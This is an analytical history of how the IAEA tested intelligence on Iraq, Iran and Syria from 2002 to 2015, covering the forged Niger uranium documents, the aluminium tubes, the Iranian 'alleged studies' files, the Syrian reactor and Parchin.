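On 24 September 2002 the British government said in a dossier on Iraq's weapons that Iraq had sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". Iraq had no nuclear power stations, so if the claim was true, Iraq probably wanted the uranium for weapons. The IAEA asked for the evidence that autumn and received documents from the United States in February 2003. On 7 March its Director General, ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic".

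### From Rome to Vienna

In October 2001 a foreign government told American intelligence that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate made from ore. Official American accounts do not name the government, but the press widely reported that it was Italy's, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*. In February 2002 the same government supplied what it called the verbatim text of a July 2000 agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons a year.

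American agencies disagreed about the story from the start. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought a sale unlikely because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines. Other analysts found the second report impressively detailed, and it matched earlier intelligence that Wissam al-Zahawie, Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, was planning a visit to Niger in February 1999. Zahawie did go, which made a uranium deal more plausible, although he could have gone for other reasons.

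The documents surfaced on 9 October 2002, when a journalist from the Italian magazine Panorama gave copies to the American embassy in Rome. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them. The CIA later described what happened next in a chronology for Congress, released with the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*. Within a week, the State Department's intelligence bureau had expressed doubts and offered the CIA copies, but the CIA did not press for them. It did not discover that it had no copies until January 2003, after the bureau warned that the documents were probably forgeries.

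By then the claim was public. On 19 December the State Department accused Iraq of leaving its "efforts to procure uranium from Niger" out of its declaration to the inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association. On 6 January Jacques Baute, the French scientist who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, asked the United States for details. On 28 January President Bush repeated the British claim in his State of the Union address.

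American officials briefed the IAEA on 4 and 5 February. They said they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims. Powell left the uranium claim out of his presentation to the Security Council because the CIA doubted the information.

The IAEA might easily have received only a summary. The CIA's instructions allowed American diplomats to pass on the information, and the diplomats took this to include the documents in their original language. This was lucky, because the CIA later found that its translations did not convey the originals' mistakes in format and grammar.

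### What Baute's team checked

The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *Who Lied to Whom?* (2003) that the IAEA received about half a dozen letters and other communications, and that Baute's team saw within a few hours that they were fake. A former Reuters reporter added in BusinessLive (2023) that a few Google searches were enough.

One letter, dated 10 October 2000, carried the signature of Allele Habibou as foreign minister, who had left that office in 1989. Anyone with a list of Niger's ministers could have caught this. But the first report to the CIA named the minister as Nassirou Sabo, so analysts reading it could not have noticed the mistake.

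Simple date checks could reveal other errors. The letter of 10 October was postmarked 28 September. Another letter, dated July 1999, referred to agreements not made until a year later. Another paper placed a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The agreement also cited Niger's constitution of 1965, although the country had adopted a new one in 1999.

The letterheads, stamps and signatures were harder to judge from public sources. ElBaradei said in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the agency had compared the papers with correspondence from various parts of Niger's government. It found flaws in the letterheads and stamps, wrong titles for some officials, and a forged signature of President Tandja Mamadou.

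The sale also made little commercial sense. The 500 tons were about a sixth of Niger's annual output, and Hersh reported that the French company controlling the two mines had already sold that entire output to power companies in France, Japan and Spain. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* quotes American analysts who thought the shipment would need 25 ten-ton lorries and a journey of at least 1,000 miles to the sea, though 500 tons would fill 50 lorries of that size. These obstacles were a good reason to doubt that Niger could deliver the uranium secretly, but they did not rule out a conversation about a sale or a corrupt official's promise.

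Iraq already had more than 500 tons of natural uranium under IAEA seal in March 2003, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). It could still have had a reason to buy more, because inspectors checked that stock regularly. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), or Butler Review, noted that Iraq would have needed imports to restart a nuclear programme in secret.

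The IAEA questioned Iraq about its contacts with Niger without revealing what was in the documents. Iraq replied that Zahawie had gone there to invite the president to Baghdad, and supplied extracts from his travel report. On 12 February inspectors asked Zahawie whether he had signed a letter about uranium on 6 July 2000. He said any such letter must be a forgery. The inspectors did not show him the documents, which prevented him from tailoring his answers to them but also from pointing out errors in them.

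The IAEA later told Butler's committee that nothing in Zahawie's manner suggested he was under pressure to hide anything. But in an interview quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), Zahawie said he learned the next day that ElBaradei was dissatisfied and that the inspectors felt he knew more than he would reveal. A witness's manner is weak evidence either way, and the case against the documents did not depend on it.

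Baute gave the Americans his analysis on 3 March, about four weeks after the handover. The obvious errors had taken only hours to find, but the IAEA also questioned Iraq and Niger and obtained outside experts' agreement before ElBaradei reported to the Security Council. The CIA wrote on 11 March, in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), that it did not dispute the finding.

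### One forgery, several governments

In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. To an American analyst this could look like independent support. But in March 2003 Baute told American diplomats that the French had based their first assessment on the same documents and now seemed embarrassed. The two governments had agreed because both had relied on the same forgery. To avoid counting such a source twice, an inspectorate has to ask each provider where its information came from, even though this is what providers are most reluctant to disclose.

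Another report should have been easy to test. In November 2002, two sources told American naval investigators in Marseille that uranium bound for Iraq was at the port of Cotonou, Benin. An American official did not examine the warehouses there until about eleven weeks later, and found that they held cotton.

It is still not certain who forged the documents. Truthdig's *‘Forgers’ of Niger Uranium Contract Named* quotes a Sunday Times report that an official investigation had allegedly traced them to two employees of Niger's embassy in Rome. Some of Hersh's sources suspected that American officials had knowingly let the false information through. The CIA's chronology points more to neglect, as one office assumed that another had dealt with the papers. The agency was explaining its own failure, but the chronology does not make it look good.

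The United States had held the documents for about 17 weeks before it shared them. If it had handed them over in October, and the IAEA had again taken four weeks, ElBaradei could have reported in November, before the State Department's accusation and Bush's address. That would still have been too late for Congress's October vote to authorise the war. He actually reported less than two weeks before the invasion. An earlier finding might not have prevented the war, since the case for it also rested on chemical and biological weapons, but governments would have had time to ask which other claims had not been checked.

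### Britain's claim that it had other intelligence

The British government did not withdraw its claim that Iraq had sought uranium. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that Britain had intelligence from several sources that the 1999 visit to Niger was about buying uranium, and separate intelligence about inquiries in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The committee judged these reports credible, partly because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. It called the dossier's claim "well-founded", since the government had said only that Iraq sought uranium, not that it bought any. Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment, so in the committee's view the forgery did not undermine that assessment.

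It is fair to distinguish between seeking uranium and buying it. A former Nigerien official had told the CIA that he thought an Iraqi delegation wanted to discuss yellowcake in mid-1999, but he knew of no contract. In the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), ElBaradei said that the forgery did not rule out that Iraq had tried to import uranium.

The committee's point about the documents is less convincing. A government can rely on a forgery without possessing it, as the CIA did when it accepted a foreign service's report of the agreement. The committee counted Britain's sources but did not explain how it knew that none of them had drawn on the forged documents. The argument from exports is also weak, because it would cast suspicion on almost any Iraqi visit to Niger.

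No one outside the British system could test the intelligence. When the CIA questioned the claim in September 2002, Britain said it had corroborating information. According to the Office of the Vice President, Britain did not share that information with the CIA. The IAEA told Butler's committee that the forged documents were the only related information it had received.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find that a Ugandan businessman offered Iraq uranium, reportedly from Congo, in 2001, and that Iraq's embassy in Nairobi turned him down. Britain's reports of an early approach could still have been partly true, but nothing made public since strongly supports them.

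### The aluminium tubes

The aluminium tubes were clearly real, and inspectors could measure them. They were made in China and seized in Jordan in June 2001 on their way to Iraq. The dispute was over what Iraq wanted them for. The CIA thought they would become rotors for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iraq said they were casings for 81-millimetre rockets.

In *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (October 2002), the CIA wrote that all intelligence experts agreed the tubes "could be used" for enrichment. It said most thought this was their purpose, but "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that the doubters included the Energy Department, which had the government's main centrifuge expertise.

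The engineering evidence supported the doubters. To make rotors, Iraq would have had to shorten the tubes and machine metal off the inside and outside. Its demand for such precise dimensions was therefore odd, since the machining would have removed the surfaces it had specified. Energy Department experts also calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Its earlier prototype, with carbon-fibre rotors, had been four to five times as effective.

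The tubes needed no such changes to be used in rockets. They matched the material and dimensions of more than 50,000 tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. US Army analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, but they called this use highly unlikely. The CIA rejected an officer's suggestion that it obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. Some analysts treated Iraq's explanation as a cover story, so they took evidence that the tubes were for rockets as further evidence of deception.

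The IAEA brought in centrifuge specialists and examined Iraqi designs, purchasing records, committee minutes and samples. It found that engineers had set the original specifications by measuring a few imported rockets, and that committees had changed them as the project struggled. ElBaradei reported on 7 March that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. He was more cautious than he had been about the Niger papers, which could be shown to be forged by errors such as naming the wrong minister, because measuring the tubes could not establish what Iraq intended to do with them. The Iraq Survey Group later reached the same conclusion, though some experts still wondered why Iraq had not used steel and why it wanted such fine tolerances.

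### An order for checking evidence

The two cases suggest that an inspectorate could sensibly begin with a document's origin and chain of custody: who obtained it, from whom, and who has handled it since. The request for 15,000 euros was a warning sign, although people also sell genuine secrets. Official stationery and stamps prove little because they can be stolen. Truthdig's *Niger Yellowcake Forgery May Have White House Ties* quotes a Vanity Fair account of a burglary at Niger's embassy in Rome, discovered on 2 January 2001, in which thieves took both. A provider may refuse to explain a document's origin, and even a perfect record of custody will not help if the first person in it was deceived.

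Inspectors can then look for contradictions within the document, which takes little effort and alerts nobody. This exposes only careless forgers. Genuine letters also contain mistakes, so a single wrong date is not enough reason to reject a file. The Niger papers failed this check because they had so many errors.

Comparing a document with outside facts, such as lists of ministers, laws and authentic letters, is more demanding. But a forger can consult the same lists, and the most important facts about a secret programme may not be in any public record. Specialists then need to ask whether the plan was technically and commercially possible. They may still accept a false story if the plan is feasible, or reject a true one if the state has chosen an inefficient method. Iraq's calutrons, for example, would have looked like an unlikely choice in 1990.

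It is usually best to get the accused state's full reply near the end of an investigation, because detailed questions reveal what evidence inspectors have. The IAEA showed that inspectors can ask general questions earlier. A denial alone is weak evidence, since Iraq had also falsely denied that its lorries were carrying calutrons. Records are more useful if inspectors can test them, as they did with the rocket designs, but a state can forge records too.

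A genuine document with false additions could pass all these checks. If someone inserted a paragraph about uranium into a real letter announcing Zahawie's visit, the minister, letterhead and date would all be right, and Iraq would confirm the visit. Each successful check would make the false paragraph more believable. To expose it, inspectors would need the original sheet, a copy from another archive, or independent evidence about the uranium talks themselves. This possibility mattered much more in the dispute over the Iranian documents, which contained no mistakes as obvious as naming a minister who had left office eleven years earlier.

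## Secret documents on Iran and late intelligence on Syria, 2004–2010

In 2004 the United States obtained a set of papers that seemed to come from inside a secret Iranian military project and were far more elaborate than the ones from Niger. In mid-July 2005 senior American intelligence officials showed a selection to the IAEA's leaders in Vienna. Broad and Sanger (2005) reported in *Relying on Computer, U.S. Seeks to Prove Iran's Nuclear Aims* that the selection came from more than a thousand pages of computer simulations and accounts of experiments. The officials said the files came from a stolen Iranian laptop, and acknowledged that the files did not prove Iran had a bomb.

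The IAEA later called the work described in these papers the "alleged studies". Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, Ali Larijani, said he was sure there were "no such documents in Iran". According to the NZ Herald, governments other than Britain, France and Germany remained sceptical. They had good reason, since American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq little more than two years earlier.

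### Uranium, explosives and a missile

Some of the papers described a small plant for converting uranium oxide into uranium tetrafluoride, or green salt, and linked it to a private Iranian company, Kimia Maadan. Green salt can be made into either uranium metal or the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran already had a large conversion plant under safeguards, so a secret one would have suggested that it wanted uranium the inspectors did not know about.

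Other papers described work with high explosives. In an implosion bomb, a shell of explosive around the core is set off at many points almost simultaneously so that the shock squeezes the core evenly. The papers covered exploding bridgewire detonators, which can fire with the precise timing this needs, and an experiment in detonating a hemispherical charge symmetrically. The collection also included a drawing of a 400-metre tunnel, which Arms Control Wonk's *Iranian Nuclear Test Shaft* (2006) discussed as a possible nuclear test site.

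The missile papers concerned the re-entry vehicle, the section of Iran's Shahab-3 that carries the payload back through the atmosphere. They described a new payload chamber and a flight sequence that ended with an explosion about 600 metres above the ground, roughly the height at which the Hiroshima bomb exploded. The IAEA argued that this height ruled out a conventional, chemical or biological payload, according to unofficial notes summarised in Iran Nuclear Watch's *ISIS Publishes IAEA Nuclear Briefing Notes* (2008).

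However, the missile files did not contain the word "nuclear". The Institute for Science and International Security complained to the New York Times in 2005 that the paper's reporters had described a warhead design when the files described a vehicle carrying an unidentified "black box". That the payload was nuclear was therefore inferred from its size and shape and the height of the explosion. The inference was reasonable, but it was stronger if the explosives papers belonged to the same project. The Washington Times (2005) reported that not all the papers were considered authentic even then.

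### How Iran learned what was in the files

The IAEA began asking Iran about these subjects in 2005, but it could show Iran the documents only when their providers agreed. ElBaradei (2008) told the Board in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* that the agency had shown Iran papers on green salt in 2006. It received permission to show the explosives papers only in early February 2008, and the missile material only in the middle of that month. According to BASIC's *Getting to Zero Update*, the United States had reversed its earlier position to allow this.

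On 22 February the agency issued a report, GOV/2008/4, questioning whether Iran had been fully open about its nuclear past. Three days later Olli Heinonen, the head of the safeguards department, briefed the member states. He showed an organisational chart of the supposed project, and according to Arms Control Wonk's *Briefings on Iran's Weaponization Work* (2008) the material included an Iranian video of mock-ups of a re-entry vehicle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge*, citing a participant's notes, reported that Heinonen said intelligence agencies in several countries had supplied corroborating evidence. Some documents were dated after 2003, the year American intelligence believed the weapons work had stopped. One diplomat could not tell whether these described continuing work or reviewed earlier work.

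Space War's *Iran Lashes Out At IAEA As New Evidence Presented On Nuclear Activities* reports that Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the intelligence "lousy" and said any undergraduate could have produced it. He also argued that missiles and explosives were outside the agency's mandate. ElBaradei replied that the Security Council had directed the agency to clarify the matter. The British ambassador, Simon Smith, dismissed the complaint that Iran had not had time to reply, saying the questions had "been around a very long time". The questions did date back to 2005, but Iran had first seen the missile documents only about ten days before the briefing.

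An annex to the agency's next report, GOV/2008/15 of 26 May, listed the documents the agency had shown to Iran. The agency acknowledged that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not permitted to give Iran copies. Iran had replied on 14 May with a 117-page presentation on all three subjects. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Iran confirmed that some of the information was true but maintained that the documents were forged and the data fabricated. The agency replied that Iran had concentrated on faults in form and format and should address the substance.

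### The missing copies

Iran said it could not prove the documents were forged without being allowed to keep copies. This objection had some merit. A person shown a letter on a screen can deny writing it, but to prove it is forged, he may need a copy so that he can compare its wording, signature and reference number with those in an archive. The IAEA itself had needed copies to expose the Niger papers as forgeries.

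Iran also cited a work plan it had negotiated with the agency in August 2007 to settle questions about its nuclear past. Soltanieh quoted its terms in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication du 4 septembre 2009 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2009). The agency would give Iran access to the documents it held, and Iran would examine them and report its assessment once it had received them all. The plan did not provide for interviews, visits or samples on this subject. Soltanieh argued that Iran had done more than it promised while the agency had done less, and that the matter was closed. He asked how anyone could accuse a country without original documents and then require it to prove its innocence.

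Iran had a fair case on the wording of the work plan. But in March 2008 the Security Council had adopted resolution 1803, which reaffirmed Iran's obligation to take steps beyond its safeguards agreement, and the work plan could not cancel that obligation. The agency also suggested steps Iran could take without copies of the documents. In August 2008 it asked Iran to mark which parts of the documents were correct and which it considered fabricated. It requested the originals of letters and contracts involving Kimia Maadan, meetings with people named in the documents, and visits to three civilian workshops. It offered to discuss ways of protecting Iran's conventional military secrets, which Iran said the investigation would expose. By mid-September Iran had not provided the information or the access.

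Iran had also been reluctant to give inspectors copies. In late 2005 inspectors in Tehran found a 15-page document on casting and machining uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in bombs. Iran said the nuclear smuggling network had sent it with centrifuge plans, though Iran had not asked for it. As the Carnegie Endowment noted, Iran let inspectors read the document again and seal it but would not give them a copy. Iran handed one over only in November 2007. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Calls U.S. Data on Iran's Nuclear Aims Unreliable*, diplomats in Vienna considered the laptop files less convincing than this document, which inspectors had found themselves.

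The providers had an obvious reason to refuse, since a full set of copies could have helped Iran trace the source and shown it which records it still needed to explain or destroy. It is less clear why they could not have released a few selected pages. ElBaradei publicly asked the providers to let the agency share as much as possible with Iran. A leaked American cable (WikiLeaks, 2009) records that Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia criticised the states withholding the documents during a 2009 Board meeting. The refusal had given Iran a complaint that other governments could support even if they did not believe its denials.

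### The case for forgery

The most persistent critic outside Iran was Gareth Porter, an American journalist. In an article carried by Common Dreams, he reported Soltanieh's objection that none of the supposedly top-secret papers had security markings and that letters from defence ministry officials lacked government seals. A senior IAEA official confirmed that the markings were missing but said, "It's not a killer argument." The official suggested that the providers might have removed them but didn't know whether they had, which implies that nobody had asked.

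The agency should have asked, because a provider could have answered without naming its source. Still, the missing markings are weaker evidence of forgery than they seem, because a forger would have known that Iranian defence documents normally carry a stamp and could easily have added one.

A more serious weakness is that the material was electronic. There was often no paper or ink to examine, and someone could alter a file without leaving signs a reader would notice. Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer who had led IAEA inspections in Iraq, told Seymour Hersh in 2011 that hundreds of pages appeared to come from a single laptop whose provenance nobody could establish.

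American accounts of where the documents came from changed. Another of Porter's articles in Common Dreams quotes a senior IAEA official as saying that the United States first attributed them to the laptop of a participant in the project and later "walked back" the story. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009) gives a different account. Intelligence officials told the institute that German intelligence had recruited an Iranian, who passed the files to his wife shortly before his arrest. They said she fled to Turkey and gave the files to the Americans. "Laptop" may only have described how the United States displayed the material. Paul Pillar, a former American intelligence officer for the Middle East, told Porter that this account "sounds unusual". Porter found it highly suspect, arguing that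 an intelligence agency would not confirm an agent's identity even after an arrest.

Iran's UN ambassador accused an Iranian opposition group of delivering fabricated evidence to Washington, RFE/RL reported. A spokesman for an opposition group that had exposed parts of the nuclear programme had denied in 2005 that it was the source of the laptop. Neither statement is strong evidence of where the laptop came from, because both parties had an interest in the answer.

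The strongest specific evidence of tampering concerned a letter that an engineering firm wrote to Kimia Maadan in May 2003 about something unrelated to green salt. The copy that a government gave the IAEA had handwritten notes naming people who appeared elsewhere in the alleged studies, which connected the company to the rest of the project. In January 2008 Iran showed inspectors the original, which had no notes. The IAEA argued that the original's existence showed a direct link between the documentation and Iran.

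That conclusion is only partly justified. The original shows that somebody who supplied the collection had access to genuine Iranian business correspondence, but it does not show that an Iranian wrote the notes. The senior official suggested to Porter that either Iran had whited out the notes or there were two originals. Inspectors could have tested the second explanation by asking the engineering firm, but Porter found no sign that they had. Porter also goes too far in treating the clean original as proof of fraud, because there could have been two originals. Whether the notes are genuine matters a great deal, because only the notes tied the letter to the alleged studies.

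Iran also questioned the connection between the three subjects, quoting an IAEA statement of 13 May 2008 that the agency had given or shown Iran no document establishing administrative links between green salt and the explosives and missile work. Soltanieh took this as proof that the files did not fit together. But the statement covered only what Iran had seen. The agency may have held other documents that it could not show, so Iran could not tell whether its objection was sound.

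Finally, some of the engineering was poor. Porter reported that Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had simulated the re-entry vehicle designs and found that none would have worked, and that Heinonen acknowledged technical flaws in the plan for the conversion plant. These flaws do little to distinguish a forgery from a real project at an early stage, because real engineers also produce designs that fail, and Iraq's genuine weapons programme had pursued some very inefficient ideas.

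### The case that the documents were genuine

Those who thought the documents were genuine relied mainly on their volume and technical coherence. One intelligence official told the institute that the files held so much experimental data that falsifying it would be extremely difficult. The IAEA found that some important parameters in the missile papers, such as dimensions, matched those in the explosives papers, so that a payload described in one set would fit the chamber described in the other.

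Matching dimensions show that the papers had a common author or came from a common project, but not which, because a single well-informed forger would also have made the dimensions match. The experimental data are better evidence that the papers are genuine, because a forger would have had to run the experiments or convincingly simulate their noise and errors. Few organisations other than a state's weapons laboratories could have done either.

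The agency also said that the information came from several member states. In May 2008 Heinonen told diplomats that around ten countries had contributed, according to Daily Alert (2008). Governments share intelligence, however, so these contributions were not necessarily independent. France's belief in the Niger sale, for example, had rested on the same forgery as America's. Jeffrey Lewis of Arms Control Wonk attached an "echo chamber warning" to the claim of corroboration, and the senior IAEA official told Porter that one organisation might have obtained the material and passed it round. Outsiders could not tell how many of the ten countries had their own source.

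Evidence that the IAEA collected itself did not have this problem. In 2008 the agency obtained information suggesting that foreign experts might have helped with the hemispherical charge. Its internal analysis also said that the documents referred to known Iranian people and institutions and, to some degree, to purchases the agency had confirmed. Porter's official was unimpressed by the names, which anyone could look up. References to purchases are harder to fake, since a forger would have to know about the purchases before the inspectors did.

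Iran's own partial confirmations were probably the best evidence available at the time. ElBaradei told the Board in September 2008 that Iran had acknowledged that names of people and organisations in the documents were right (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*). Iran also accepted that letters and contracts involving Kimia Maadan existed, and said it had worked on exploding bridgewire detonators for civil and conventional military purposes. These admissions moved part of the argument from whether the work had happened to what it was for. They did not show that the documents describing the work were authentic, because a forger could have included accurate details.

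By 2009 a careful reader could have concluded that much of the activity was real without being sure about particular documents, and this was roughly the IAEA's position. In its August 2009 report, the IAEA said that it had limited means to authenticate the papers independently and was checking them against other sources and its own findings. Soltanieh wrote, incorrectly, that the report had confirmed Iran's view that the allegations were baseless.

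Later evidence settled some of the dispute. In its final assessment in 2015, the agency found that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's summary, *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. Two of the workshops in the missile papers existed and had the capabilities the papers described. In 2008 Iran had denied any experiments on initiating a hemispherical charge symmetrically, but in 2015 it told the agency that it had needed to develop multipoint initiation, a way of setting off an explosive at many places at once, for conventional weapons. Documents that Israel later took from an Iranian archive also refer to Project 110, the warhead project named in the alleged studies, according to Albright, Heinonen and Stricker's *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

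These findings make it very unlikely that someone invented the whole collection, but they do not show who wrote the notes on the Kimia Maadan letter, how the files left Iran, or whether every document was genuine.

### The assessment ElBaradei did not publish

IAEA officials disagreed about how much to say before such evidence existed. Experts in the agency, including a nuclear weapons specialist, prepared a 67-page paper called "Possible Military Dimensions of Iran's Nuclear Program". It used the American files, other states' intelligence and procurement data. Porter reported that from September 2008 Heinonen's safeguards department pressed to publish it as an annex to a regular report. ElBaradei and the department responsible for external relations and policy opposed relying on the intelligence in this way. Some officials wanted the agency to state plainly that it could not confirm the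 documents were authentic.

Western governments sided with the safeguards department. In August 2009 the United States and other powers were urging the agency to disclose what it had (Kearney 2009, *Western Nations Push IAEA to Disclose*). The Associated Press published parts of the paper on 17 September, and the institute released longer excerpts on 2 October, warning that they came from a working document still subject to revision.

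The paper's most striking claim was that Iran knew enough to design and build a "workable implosion nuclear device". Much of the rest was more tentative. The paper described the missile's new payload as "quite likely to be nuclear", but said that Iran could not yet fit a nuclear payload to the missile with any confidence that it would work. It stated only a suspicion that the uranium metal document belonged to a larger package of design information. Porter fairly objected that documents about work in 2002 and 2003 could not show that Iran "may still be conducting" a programme. His dismissal of the paper as mere suspicion was less fair, since it also drew on material from several states and on the agency's own investigations.

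Both sides in the agency had a reasonable case. Member states were being asked to vote on Iran, and a summary would have let them judge the evidence. But publishing one would have put the IAEA's name on intelligence that it could not fully authenticate and had not been allowed to let Iran examine. The leak was worse than either publishing or withholding the summary, because newspapers repeated the boldest findings as the agency's view when the agency had not adopted them and nobody had to defend them.

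ElBaradei retired at the end of November 2009, and Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded him. In February 2010 Amano's first report on Iran raised the possibility that the country was working on a warhead at the time, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Cites Possible Iran Warhead Efforts*. An American cable published by WikiLeaks (2010) records that Heinonen was pleased he could "finally" tell Soltanieh what he thought. The safeguards department had held similar views for more than a year, so the tone probably changed more because of the new Director General than because of new evidence. Amano published a detailed annex in November 2011.

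### The reactor in Syria

The IAEA received the Iranian papers years before it could verify them. The intelligence on Syria concerned a building that inspectors could have visited, but it reached the agency only after the building had been destroyed. Israeli aircraft bombed the site, at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. The United States had already known about the building for several months, but it did not give its information to the IAEA until 24 April 2008. On the same day, it told the public that the building had been a nearly finished reactor for producing plutonium, built with North Korean help. The evidence included photographs taken inside.

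The next day, ElBaradei deplored the failure to inform the agency in time for it to establish the facts, and criticised Israel for using force before inspectors could do their work. President Bush said that earlier disclosure might have led to a confrontation in the Middle East or Syrian retaliation. That explains the public silence in the weeks after the attack better than it explains why Washington told the IAEA nothing in confidence for seven and a half months, although Washington may have feared that the agency could not keep the secret or would have to tell its Board.

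Sharing the information before the bombing would have carried a different risk. Syria had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so the agency would probably have had to request a special inspection, which North Korea had refused in 1993. Syria might also have refused, disguised the building or hurried to load it with fuel. But a refusal while the building was standing would have given other governments evidence to weigh, and if Syria had let inspectors in, they could have compared the photographs with the building itself.

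When inspectors reached Dair Alzour in June 2008, Syria had already cleared away the ruins and put up another building. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, but the agency considered this unlikely. Syria would not allow another visit to the site or any visit to three other places that the agency thought might be connected. It argued that these were military sites with no nuclear role and that it had no obligation to say more about them (IAEA, 2009). The agency was also asking about unexplained uranium particles found at a small research reactor in Damascus.

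Inspectors still had satellite pictures from before and after the attack, information about Syrian purchases, and their own samples. They compared the building's size and layout with those of known reactors and studied the pumping system that could have supplied it with cooling water. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June the Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

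The three other places stayed closed to environmental sampling until 2024. In September 2025 the agency reported that inspectors had found a significant number of processed natural uranium particles at one of them. Some of the particles were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards reactor fuel. By then the government that had built at Dair Alzour had fallen, and its successor said it had no information that could explain the particles.

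## The IAEA publishes and then closes its case on Iran, 2011–2015

On 8 November 2011 Amano sent the Board of Governors the kind of detailed assessment that ElBaradei had withheld, and the agency made it public ten days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011) has ten pages on Iran's nuclear programme, followed by an annex on possible military dimensions. The agency found its information "overall, credible". It believed that Iran had run a structured programme of work relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some of this work "may still be ongoing".

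### Who told the IAEA what

Most of the detail still came from the documents on the alleged studies. In the annex, the IAEA (2011) said it had met several times with the state that supplied them, to ask what forensic tests that state had done and where the material came from. More than ten states had sent other information, including financial and purchasing records and details of travel by people said to be involved. The agency also drew on satellite pictures, scientific papers, inspections and interviews. In 2007, for instance, a member of the smuggling network told the agency that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive.

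The IAEA did not reveal what answers it got about the forensic tests. It called its sources "independent" without explaining how it knew that several of the ten states were not repeating one report. It did not name any of the states. Readers could sometimes tell that two claims came from "the same Member State", but they could not count how many of the annex's twelve topics depended on a single provider.

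The agency's judgment of "overall, credible" applied to the whole file, so individual items could still be wrong. To judge a particular claim, readers had to check how the agency had worded it. The agency had "been able to verify" a few things itself, and it had "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives. Much more often, it had only "received information" that Iran had done something, or might have.

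The passage on multipoint initiation shows why these differences matter. The agency had confirmed for itself that the design existed and which country it came from, and nuclear-weapon states had told it that some known weapons use the design. But the claim that Iran had tested it in a large experiment in 2003 came from one state. The confirmed facts made that claim more plausible but didn't show that the experiment took place. That state's information also led the agency to place the experiments "in the region of Marivan", a town near the Iraqi border. Four years later, the agency corrected this to a location called "Marivan" that was not in that region, so inspectors relying on the annex could have searched the wrong part of the country.

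The agency acknowledged that it knew less about the years after 2003. Two states had told it about computer modelling of a bomb core in 2008 and 2009. One state had alleged a four-year project, starting in about 2006, on a neutron source, which starts the chain reaction in a bomb. These claims mattered most to governments deciding what to do about Iran in 2011, yet each came from only one or two states.

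Before concluding that the payload in the missile papers must be nuclear, the agency consulted experts from states that had not supplied the papers. According to the agency, Iran had agreed in May 2008 that the papers, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons programme, so the two sides were left arguing about whether the papers were genuine. The agency had since seen documents linking the green salt project to the missile work, a link it had been unable to show Iran in 2008. It did not say who had shown it these documents.

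### The explosives chamber at Parchin

In the early 2000s a member state told the agency that Iran was testing high explosives, possibly with nuclear materials, at Parchin, a large military complex near Tehran. Inspectors picked out areas of interest from satellite images, and Iran let them visit twice in 2005. They found nothing relevant. The agency later concluded that the building it was looking for had not been in any of those areas.

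By 2011 member states had given the IAEA a much more precise claim that Iran had installed a large cylinder at Parchin in 2000 and put up a building around it. The cylinder could contain the explosion of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. That would be enough for a hydrodynamic experiment, in which engineers compress a mock bomb core, made of a metal such as tungsten, so violently that it flows like a liquid.

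Commercial satellite images fitted this account. The agency also had evidence from the foreign expert, whom it had met but did not name. Journalists identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked in the Soviet nuclear weapons complex. The agency had established by three separate routes that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. One of his publications helped the agency confirm the cylinder's dimensions and date of construction.

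Danilenko's stated job in Iran was to help make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form when certain explosives detonate in a closed vessel. A nanodiamond specialist has an innocent reason to design an explosion chamber. He would also know much that a bomb designer needs, and a member state told the agency that he had spent much of his career on such technology in a nuclear weapons programme. That is evidence of what he could have taught the Iranians, but not of what he did teach them. His publication is also limited corroboration, because anyone inventing a story about Parchin could have read it. The agency did not say whether the publication placed the chamber at Parchin.

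In February 2012 the agency asked to see the building, and Iran did not let it in for more than three and a half years. During that time, commercial satellites photographed extensive work at the site. Iran covered the building, removed or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Iran also demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

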